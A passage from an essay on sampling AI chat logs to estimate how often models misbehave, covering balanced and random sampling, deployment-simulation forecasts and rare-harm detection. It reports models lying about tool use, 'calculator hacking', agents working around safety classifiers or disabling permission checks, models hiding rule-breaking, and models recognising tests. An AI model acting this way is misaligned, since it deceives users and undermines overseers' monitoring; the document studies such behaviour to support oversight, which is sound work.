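Suppose 2,000 people ask a chatbot how to get into somebody else's phone, and it helps 100 of them. If the summaries cover only the request, and each reads "the user asks how to unlock another person's phone", all 2,000 embeddings are identical. The inequality then fails, because a function of the embedding can't be both 1 and 0 at the same point. Robertson and colleagues explicitly require, in their version of the theorem, that units with identical known characteristics have identical outcomes after adjusting for their chances of selection. In the table's notation, *r* is 5% for these requests, however good the embedding model is.

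Embedding the full transcript may not solve the problem. If the embedding model averages over tokens, a 20-token refusal in a 2,000-token transcript contributes 1% of the average. In an agent run, the harmful act may be one command among hundreds.

A company could instead prompt the summariser to describe what the system did. This should bring the embeddings of harmful transcripts closer together, as long as the summariser detects the harm. But a model that can detect harm across a million transcripts is already close to being a grader, and its labels would probably be a better basis for choosing a sample than the embeddings.

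### What a random sample guarantees

Simple random sampling requires no assumption about *h*, because its estimate is right on average wherever the harmful transcripts lie in the embedding space. Tillé and Wilhelm (2016), in *Probability Sampling Designs*, point out that an estimate is unbiased as long as every unit has a non-zero chance of selection and each sampled unit is weighted by the inverse of its chance. They call "representativity" completely misleading, because it rests on the intuition that a sample must be a scale copy of the population.

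A random sample also lets an auditor calculate a margin of error. An auditor who finds 10 harmful transcripts in 1,000 can report a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That interval is wide, and a company would need to read far more transcripts to detect a fall from 1% to 0.8%. *Metric Match* (2026), a method for choosing which outputs people should check when they evaluate language-model graders, is motivated by the same problem. It notes that random selection is the usual practice but has high variance when the budget is small.

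Herding is deterministic, so running it twice on the same log with the same settings produces the same 1,000 transcripts. If 10 of them are harmful, the auditor can still estimate a prevalence of 1%, but the usual standard error formula doesn't apply because it assumes a random sample. The estimate may also be consistently biased. When two transcripts have nearly the same embedding, herding tends to pick the one with more similar transcripts in the log. If harm is more common in slightly unusual transcripts, the subset will understate its prevalence, and rerunning herding will produce the same underestimate.

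The matched estimate could still be more accurate, since a small bias can cause less error than random variation. But the auditor could not show this from the matched subset alone.

### The Italian census sample

Statisticians had much the same dispute over a census. In the 1920s the Italian statistical office planned to destroy the family records from the 1921 census to make room for a new one, keeping about 15% for future research. According to Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Corrado Gini and his colleague Galvani decided to keep all the records from 29 of the 214 districts. They considered choosing the districts at random, but calculated that the sample's average income would have only about an 8% chance of coming acceptably close to the national figure. So they picked districts that together matched the national averages of seven characteristics,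 including the birth rate.

The sample matched the seven averages well but often matched other characteristics poorly. Distributions, including those of the seven characteristics themselves, matched even less well than averages did. Gini and Galvani were dissatisfied and questioned whether a "generally representative sample" could have any precise meaning.

Neyman's main objection was that the method depended on assumptions that nobody could check without a much larger survey. Estimating income from districts matched on the birth rate assumes that average income changes linearly with the birth rate. Neyman plotted the two for all the districts and found that the relationship was far from linear.

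He also built a small example with nine districts in which every sample matched the known characteristic exactly. One sample's estimate was 0.14 too low when the relationship was a straight line. When he made the relationship curved, the same districts gave an estimate of 5 for a true average of 3. The match was equally good in both cases, so its quality could not be used to detect the larger error.

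A further objection was that 29 huge districts are too few units for errors to average out. This doesn't apply to 1,000 transcripts. Kernel methods also improve on Gini and Galvani by matching whole distributions instead of seven averages, and they don't require a linear relationship between the outcome and the known characteristics. But they still assume that the outcome follows those characteristics, and Neyman's point about accuracy, that without random selection there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors", applies to them in full.

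Neyman instead proposed calling a method "representative" if it lets the statistician state the accuracy of the results "irrespectively of the unknown properties of the population studied". His example was a survey of Polish workers that divided the country into 113 strata and drew 1,621 small districts at random from within them. Before the full census figures were available to check against, he could calculate that the error was very unlikely to exceed about 5%.

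Galvani later reached a similar view, writing in 1951 that a purposive sample can represent only the characteristics used to select it, and that random methods are preferable (Langel and Tillé, 2011, *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory*). Non-random methods have still remained in wide use (Kalton, 2023, *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*).

### Random samples that also match

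A sample can be both matched and random, because a statistician can restrict the draw to samples that match the population and still give every unit its intended chance of selection.

The obvious way to build a matched subset is to draw many random samples and keep the one with the lowest MMD. Tillé and Wilhelm warn that this kind of procedure makes units near the centre of the data more likely to be selected than extreme ones. An auditor worried about unusual transcripts would want the opposite. Kernel thinning may have a similar problem, because its final selection and swaps could make some transcripts more likely to appear than others.

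The cube method, from Deville and Tillé's *Efficient balanced sampling* (2004), avoids this. It starts with a list of every transcript's chance of selection, here 0.001, and changes the numbers at random until each is 0 or 1. Each change sets at least one number to 0 or 1 and leaves every transcript's chance the same on average. The changes also keep the estimated totals of chosen "balancing variables" at their true values. Tillé (2011), in *Ten years of balanced sampling with the cube method*, illustrates this with a sample of two units out of four, where the only condition is that the numbers always add up to 2:

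(½, ½, ½, ½) → (⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 0) → (1, ½, ½, 0) → (1, 0, 1, 0)

With more conditions, the method usually reaches a point where no change keeps every total exact, and it then matches the totals only approximately. The French census uses this method to sort small municipalities into five balanced groups and surveys one group each year.

A matched subset is useful for an audit because its estimate stays unbiased even if the balancing variables are wrong or irrelevant. If the embedding used for balancing doesn't predict harm, the estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample. If the embedding predicts harm well, the error is smaller, because only the variation in harm that the balancing variables can't explain contributes to it.

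The method works only with few balancing variables. Tillé reports that, with *p* variables and *n* sampled units, the relative error in the variables' totals is at most of order *p*/*n*, compared with 1/√*n* for simple random sampling. For 1,000 transcripts balanced on all 768 numbers of an embedding, *p*/*n* is 0.77 and 1/√*n* is 0.03, so the bound does not show that balancing improves on random sampling. Reducing the embeddings to their 20 most important directions first would lower *p*/*n* to 0.02. More variables also make the estimated margin of error less stable.

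**The local pivotal method** spreads the sample out instead of fixing its totals. It repeatedly takes two neighbouring transcripts and randomly moves selection probability from one to the other. If each has a 0.001 chance of selection, a coin toss gives one of them 0.002 and the other 0. The transcript with 0.002 is then paired with another neighbour. The method rarely selects two near-copies, but each transcript's overall chance is still 0.001. Surveyors developed it for geographical maps, and Tillé and Wilhelm note that it works just as well when the distances come from other characteristics, so it would also work with embeddings.

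Robertson and colleagues' algorithm comes closest to a randomised version of the matched subset. It first draws, say, 100 candidate samples by a random procedure. It then goes through the candidates in pairs, swapping a unit from one for a unit from the other whenever this lowers their combined energy distance from the population. Finally, it picks one of the 100 at random. A swap doesn't change how many candidates contain a unit, so it doesn't change any unit's chance of selection.

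For samples of 1,000 from the invented log, 100 candidates would require about 10^12 distance calculations if each transcript got as many chances to swap as in the tests with samples of 50. Herding on the full log would require about as many.

The margin of error is hard to estimate for all three methods. The usual formulas require the chance that any two units appear in the sample together, which is hard to calculate for these designs and can be zero for near neighbours, so statisticians use approximations. In the Meuse tests, intervals meant to contain the true total 95% of the time did so 96% to 97% of the time with the swapping method, but only 91% of the time in one case with a method that combines the cube with spreading. Robertson and colleagues don't guarantee that their approximation will hold elsewhere, and they tested it on only one real population.

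### Adjusting after sampling

An auditor can also draw a simple random sample and then reweight it to match known proportions in the log, which is called post-stratification. Suppose 230 of the 1,000 sampled transcripts are about health, while health makes up 20% of the log. Each health transcript gets a weight of 200/230, or 0.87, and each of the others gets 800/770, or 1.04. If the auditor finds 12 harmful transcripts and 10 of them are about health, the estimated share of harmful transcripts falls from 1.2% to 1.08%. Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020), in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, describe an extension called raking, which adjusts for several characteristics in turn until the sample matches the totals for each. Their software can also choose an equally weighted subset that matches known averages. Gini and Galvani worked on a version of this selection problem some ninety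 years earlier.

These adjustments are convenient for outside audits because they require only totals for the whole log, whereas balanced sampling requires the characteristics of every transcript. Tillé recommends balancing first and then making a small adjustment.

The groups have to be fairly large. If the auditor used 1,000 equal clusters, about 37% of them would have no transcript in the sample and so nothing to weight. A few dozen broad topics would work, but as the table shows, correcting for topics does little to improve estimates of harms that are rare within every topic.

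### Evidence from text

Most tests of balanced and spread sampling come from studies of forests and soil and from official surveys. *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (2026) is closer to an audit. Its system groups documents by their embeddings, samples from each group, and updates confidence intervals for an estimate as a language model reads more documents. If the answers within a group vary too much, the system splits the group. This addresses the main weakness of matching on embeddings, because the system uses the labels to find where the embedding fails to separate the answers.

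In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), a language model labels every document, and people label a sample and use their labels to correct the model's errors. The paper derives the conditions under which stratifying that sample gives a more precise estimate than simple random sampling, including for a plain average such as prevalence.

Stratified sampling clearly outperformed simple random sampling in a test with central bank documents. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured how accurately a model identified paragraphs about wages in notes from meetings with businesses. It divided the paragraphs into ten strata by the model's predicted probability and drew 60 from each. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates varied less than those from simple random samples. For recall, the share of true wage paragraphs that the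 model found, the variance was almost three times smaller. But this method had two advantages that a subset matched on topic embeddings lacks. Its strata were based on a score for the thing being measured, and it sampled the rare high-scoring paragraphs at a much higher rate than the rest.

A company can check in advance which information is worth matching on. If a grader has already labelled a random part of the log, the company can find the nearest neighbours of each flagged transcript and calculate the share that the grader also flagged. That share is a rough estimate of *r*. If it is 5%, matching on those embeddings won't noticeably improve the estimate, but if it is 50%, a balanced random sample could be as precise as an ordinary random sample nearly twice its size.

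## How well do random samples of real traffic predict how often a model misbehaves?

In theory, a simple random sample gives the right prevalence on average. Williams and colleagues ran a harder test, using random samples of real ChatGPT conversations with one model to forecast how often the next model would misbehave. They then compared the forecasts with how often it misbehaved after release. Their results are the best available evidence on how well proportional samples of chat traffic work in practice.

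### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation starts from the log of a model already in use. The researchers pick a user's message uniformly at random and keep the conversation up to and including that message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. They repeat this a couple of hundred thousand times to collect the model's replies to ordinary requests. Automated graders check the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share they flag for each kind is its forecast rate.

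One of Clio's two sampling schemes samples by message, which makes it more likely to include long conversations. This works for estimating the failure rate per reply, but an auditor who wants the share of conversations that contain a failure would have to sample differently.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. The samples of real traffic contained about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, after OpenAI excluded several kinds of traffic.

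The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts shortly before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts.

The same graders measured both the forecasts and the outcomes. If a grader misses half of all cases, the forecast can look accurate even though the forecast and measured rates are both half the true rate. The study therefore tests how well a sample predicts the grader's verdicts on real traffic, which is narrower than predicting misbehaviour itself.

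### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two forecasts that require fewer resources. The first reuses each rate from the previous model. The second uses Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts that OpenAI collected from real traffic because earlier models had misbehaved on them.

Failure rates on hard prompts are very different from failure rates in real traffic. GPT-5.1 failed on 8.7% of the hard prompts about sexual content involving minors, while the grader flagged 9.4 replies per 100,000 in real traffic, a rate about 900 times lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". To get a usable forecast, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category relating the logarithms of the hard-prompt failure rate and the real rate. Each line is based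 on only three earlier models.

The hard prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any hard prompt, so they showed no change. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

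The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Estimate from hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
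| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The simulation predicted rates of misbehavior more accurately than the hard prompts in six of the nine categories they share. In non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt, so the hard-prompt estimate was 16 times too low. A test across the nine categories gave *p* = 0.047, just below the usual threshold for significance. But Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected a programming error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation was more accurate in eight of the nine categories.

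A proportional sample probably estimates rates better than a hand-picked hard set, though the evidence is stronger for predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than for predicting the exact rate. Some of the advantage may also come from sample size. Several models never failed in an entire category of the hard set, so it is unlikely to contain hundreds of thousands of prompts.

The simulation did no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Its forecasts were closer to the observed rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were true, and common misbehaviour affects it most. The simulation predicted almost exactly that lying about tools would triple, but its poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that gain. An earlier version of the analysis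 put the simulation ahead, but it contained a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

The simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The first comparison necessarily favors the simulation, because it includes only categories where the rate moved, and nobody knows before a release which those will be. Still, a company deciding whether to release a model cares most about the rates that are going to jump, and a no-change forecast can never predict a jump.

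Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

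Chance explains some of the error for rare behaviour. In 200,000 replies, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 should occur about 20 times, give or take four or five. The forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism is based on two or three replies. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 replies per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

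An error like this could arise because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulated environment (the software and tools around the model) differed from the real one. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own real conversations again. In this test the model and the requests are the same as in real use, so any difference between the simulated and real rates, apart from chance, must come from the environment.

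They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to two sets of conversations, one from its own users and one from GPT-5.2's users. The environment was the same for both, so the difference shows the effect of the older conversations. The errors from the environment and the older conversations multiply, and they can partly cancel. If the environment makes a rate five times too low and the older conversations make it two times too high, the forecast is 2.5 times too low.

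Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed.

This is good news for an auditor who reads the log of a model already in use. The replies in that log are real, so the auditor avoids the source of the study's worst errors. The factor of 2.5 is more relevant here, but even that comes from a sample of an earlier model's traffic.

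Models often recognise tests and may behave better in them. When asked whether transcripts came from a test or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluation transcripts. But realistic requests evidently weren't enough to predict every rate accurately, since calculator hacking depends on how a tool behaves.

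Agents are harder to simulate because one run can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by company employees. When the second model had no extra information, a judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart, when the second model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only network services.

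OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, running a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in this simulation.

### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues also ran an automated search for misbehaviour outside the 20 categories, and found no new kind in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They had calculated beforehand that a behaviour with a rate of about 0.003% would occur 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten occurrences. So if the search detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times, a new kind of misbehaviour at or above that rate is very unlikely.

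The only evidence for that "if" is a single case, in which a search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found calculator hacking before the model's release. Calculator hacking was unusually common in GPT-5.1, and a subtler failure could occur far more than ten times without the search detecting it. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not be in the sample.

### Rates drift while the model stays the same

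Weekly figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 show that misbehaviour rates can change a good deal during a single model's deployment. For the typical category, rates varied more within a deployment than between one model and the next. The difference between models was larger than the variation within a deployment only for the categories with the largest changes.

The cause is unclear. Users may have changed what they asked for, but OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from long periods, hoping for broader coverage, and now think the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

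A margin of error covers only the period the sample came from. An auditor who compares the week before an update with the week after may mistake ordinary drift in the misbehavior rate for an effect of the update, however many transcripts they read. Sampling several weeks on each side would at least show how much the rate varies without an update.

Drift also limits how much a matched subset could improve a forecast. If a rate changes by a third from March to April, a subset that reproduces March's log perfectly will still be wrong about April by that third. Drawing the sample later would often be more useful.

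### Public chats as a substitute

Outside auditors usually can't sample a company's log, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 randomly chosen conversations.

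Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A random sample from the wrong population is therefore less accurate but still informative, even when its conversations are two to three years out of date.

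In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared WildChat rates with real rates for five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An auditor could use forecasts like these to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but they would be little help in telling whether a rate had doubled.

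The five models were also ranked within each category, which removes the advantage of knowing that some categories are always common. The average rank correlation with real traffic was 0.57. WildChat requests produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the original chats came from models that didn't do this. Old requests can therefore trigger new failures, because misbehavior depends on the model as well as the request.

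Predictions were least accurate for six categories of behaviour connected with tools and long tasks, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. Errors for these categories were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A sample can't show how a model behaves over a long task if the collection it comes from contains hardly any long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

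In a separate test, Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these models agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This might mean that a model's replies in ordinary chats reveal something about its dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores depend largely on ordinary failures. Another concern is that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models, and the other judge they tried, o3, is also from OpenAI.

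WildChat would be a good dataset for testing matching. A company could publish the mean embedding of its recent traffic, or just the share of each topic, and an outsider could choose WildChat conversations to fit. If the average error fell from 2.44 towards 1.75, matching would have corrected part of the difference between the two populations. Matching could reduce the share of greetings, but it couldn't add the agent runs that WildChat lacks.

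### The missing comparison

Williams and colleagues compared a random sample with a hard set. They did not test a matched subset or k-means prototypes, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of these methods with random sampling on chat logs. The closest results come from methods designed to find problems. OpenAI found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain problems under its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, its newer tool, LASER, selects data worth evaluating by combining simple classifiers on embeddings with reasoning models. Both methods could help an auditor find failures, but neither is designed to produce a sample that preserves the log's proportions.

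OpenAI could run the missing comparison on data it already has. The graders have labelled about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4, so the rate of misbehavior in the whole set is known. Researchers could select subsets by kernel herding, by k-means and at random, and see which subset's rate is closest to that of the whole set.

Subsets of 1,000 replies would be too small for this test, because a random one would contain only about three fabricated facts, the most common of the 20 categories, and about 14 cases across all 20. A random sample of 20,000 replies would contain about 64 fabricated facts, give or take eight, so a method that reliably came within four of that number would be noticeably more accurate. Herding's single subset could be accurate by luck, so the researchers would need to repeat the test on many separate weeks or random portions of the log. They should also give the prototypes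 their cluster weights, to avoid repeating the unfair comparison in Krishna and colleagues' experiments.

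## Do matched subsets include rare but dangerous transcripts?

Matched subsets usually don't include rare but dangerous transcripts. In the invented log, 100 of the 1,000,000 transcripts are dangerous, so a matched subset of 1,000 should contain only 0.1 of them on average. A simple random sample of that size has a 9.5% chance of including at least one, and matching can hardly improve on that.

The cube method and the local pivotal method both match the log while giving every transcript a 0.001 chance of selection. Their samples contain 0.1 dangerous transcripts on average, so at most 10% of samples can contain one or more. Simple random sampling at the same rate already includes a dangerous transcript in about 9.5% of samples, so matching adds at most half a percentage point. It adds that much only if no sample contains two or more dangerous transcripts.

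Kernel herding is deterministic, so chance plays no part in whether it picks a dangerous transcript. If the 100 dangerous transcripts are similar only to one another, they form their own kind, with a shortfall of only 0.1 at the thousandth pick. Herding picks from the kind with the largest shortfall, which will probably be an ordinary one. In the example with kinds A, B and C, the rarest kind had a shortfall of 0.48 when herding first picked it. The dangerous kind would reach that level at about the 4,800th pick.

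An auditor who reads transcripts at random would have to read about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is dangerous. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

### Zero cases in 1,000 readings

An auditor who reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds nothing dangerous has still learned something. If a small fraction *p* of the log is dangerous, the chance that *n* random readings include none is close to *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore rule out any rate above

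3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading about a series of operations with no deaths. They give the rule for samples of more than 30.

For 1,000 readings the limit is 0.3%, which would be 7.5 million messages a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion.

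The rule assumes the auditor recognises every dangerous transcript they read. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. The rule also assumes random selection, so an auditor who finds nothing in a herded subset can't use it.

### How rare are real harms?

AI companies published enough figures in 2025 and 2026 to show which harms a sample of 1,000 transcripts would probably include. Some of these figures describe what users write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the model may respond well to most of these messages.

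The model's failures are rarer. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. It reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 and encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence in 32.1.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a less obvious harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs or value judgements, or to lead the user to act against their own values. In some, for example, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. Anthropic estimates that the most common severe form, distorted beliefs about reality, occurs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up ratings than average, so an auditor can't rely on complaints to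 find them.

The published figures for agents are mostly upper limits. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring found Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, and occasionally launching other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of that model broke rules they appeared to recognise and hid that they had done so in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing.

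| Behaviour | Source | Published rate | Chance of at least one in 1,000 random readings | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User appears severely vulnerable | Sharma and colleagues | 1 in 300 conversations | 96% | 900 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | Anthropic | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 54% | 3,900 |
| User shows signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | OpenAI | 0.05% of messages | 39% | 6,000 |
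| Model encourages emotional dependence | Williams and colleagues | 0.032% of replies | 27% | 9,300 |
| User shows possible psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 0.01% of messages | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| Model reinforces delusions, mania or paranoia | Williams and colleagues | 0.0052% of replies | 5% | 58,000 |
| Model gives unsafe help with self-harm | Williams and colleagues | 0.0037% of replies | 4% | 81,000 |
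| Agent works around safety controls | Anthropic | under 0.01% of completions | under 9.5% | over 30,000 |
| Model breaks rules and covers its tracks | Anthropic | under 0.001% of interactions | under 1% | over 300,000 |

The 0.01% rate in the invented log is therefore realistic, and may even be too high for the worst behaviour. Severe vulnerability is the only harm in the table common enough that reading 1,000 transcripts would almost certainly turn up a case, and it describes the user rather than the AI's behaviour.

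The calculations treat each message, reply or conversation as one reading. A transcript can contain many replies, so where the table uses a rate per reply, the chance per transcript is higher than the one shown. OpenAI's figures also vary by unit, with possible psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week.

Rates this low are also hard to measure. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a grader that catches every case but also flags one harmless message in 10,000 will produce an estimate about twice the true rate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

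The most serious misbehaviour may be rarer than anything in the table. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs triggered alerts of moderate severity, many during deliberate tests by staff. No real run triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. By the rule of three, even 10 million runs without a case would rule out rates above 3 in 10 million, but only for behaviour the monitor can detect.

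Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Its chance of appearing is 9.5%, the same as in the invented audit, because the failure is a thousand times rarer and the sample a thousand times larger, which leaves the expected number of cases at 0.1. Yet at 2.5 billion messages a day, something that happens once in 10 million messages happens 250 times a day.

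### Why the MMD barely registers the omission

A company might hope that a very low MMD would at least show that its subset left out nothing important. To see why it can't, let the dangerous transcripts be a fraction ε of the log, and suppose that a subset contains none of them but matches all the others perfectly. The log's mean embedding is a weighted average of two parts:

(1 − ε) × (mean embedding of the ordinary transcripts) + ε × (mean embedding of the dangerous ones)

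The subset's mean embedding equals that of the ordinary transcripts. Subtracting one from the other leaves

MMD = ε × (MMD between the ordinary and the dangerous transcripts)

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between any two distributions is at most √2, so the omission adds at most √2ε to the MMD. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit in squared form, 2ε², for a benchmark that compares machine-generated text with real text, and warns that a generator can have a small MMD while completely missing a rare kind of text.

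A subset can have an excellent MMD score and still miss every dangerous transcript. For the 100 dangerous transcripts, ε is 0.0001, so omitting them adds at most 0.00014 to the MMD. A typical random subset of 1,000 has an MMD of about 0.03, more than 200 times as much. A group's absence alone could produce an MMD of 0.03 only if the group made up at least 2% of the log, or over 20,000 transcripts.

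Including a dangerous transcript can worsen a subset's MMD score. If a group of dangerous transcripts makes up 0.01% of the logs, including one in a subset of 1,000 makes the group's share 0.1%, which is 0.09 percentage points too high. Leaving the group out makes its share only 0.01 points too low. If the group is unlike everything else, the subset with the lowest MMD will include another kind of transcript instead whenever that kind is further below its share of the logs.

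Deleting all 100 dangerous transcripts before drawing a random sample can also improve the average score. Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between ordinary transcripts, 0.4 between an ordinary and a dangerous one, and 1 between dangerous ones. The remaining transcripts are slightly more alike than the full set, so samples of them vary less. This outweighs the error from the omission, and the average squared MMD falls by just under 0.01%. The change is too small to notice, but an audit needs a score that gets worse when dangerous transcripts are left out.

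This insensitivity is an advantage for statisticians who regard outliers as contamination, but an auditor is looking for the outliers. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019) uses it to fit statistical models to data that contain outliers. With *n* data points and a fraction ε of outliers, the error is of the order of 1/√*n* or ε, whichever is larger. Ignoring constants, 1,000 data points could include about 32 outliers of any kind before the outliers dominated the error.

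Some other measures are sensitive to omissions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution accounts for another, becomes infinite if the subset gives zero probability to anything in the log. But every subset of 1,000 leaves out 999,000 transcripts, so its divergence is infinite whether or not it includes a dangerous one. The measure becomes useful only after someone has sorted the transcripts into groups. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting how often specified events and subgroups occur, but someone must likewise choose those events and subgroups first.

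### When k-means keeps a rare group

K-means has a better chance in principle of including rare but dangerous transcripts, because it minimises total squared distance, and a small group far from everything else can add a lot to that total. Suppose the 100 dangerous transcripts have an average squared distance of 1.0 from the nearest centre. If giving them their own centre lowered that average to 0.3, it would reduce the total error by 100 × 0.7 = 70. With embeddings of length 1, an average squared distance of 0.3 means that the transcripts have an average cosine of about 0.7 with one another.

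An equally tight ordinary cluster of 1,000 transcripts has a total error of 300. Under the limiting theory, doubling the number of centres in a region of 20-dimensional space multiplies the error by 2^(−2/20), or 0.93, so splitting the cluster would reduce its error by about 20. For a round, normally distributed cluster, the reduction is only about 10. Placing a centre in the rare group reduces the error much more, although that group holds a tenth as many transcripts.

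Because the number of clusters is fixed at 1,000, giving the rare group its own centre leaves one fewer for the ordinary transcripts. By the same theory, this raises their clustering error by around 30 units if all the remaining centres shift, or by a little over 40 if two neighbouring clusters merge. The total error still falls, but with these distances it would not fall for groups of fewer than about 40 transcripts.

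The best possible set of 1,000 centres would therefore include one for the dangerous group, and its prototype would be a dangerous transcript.

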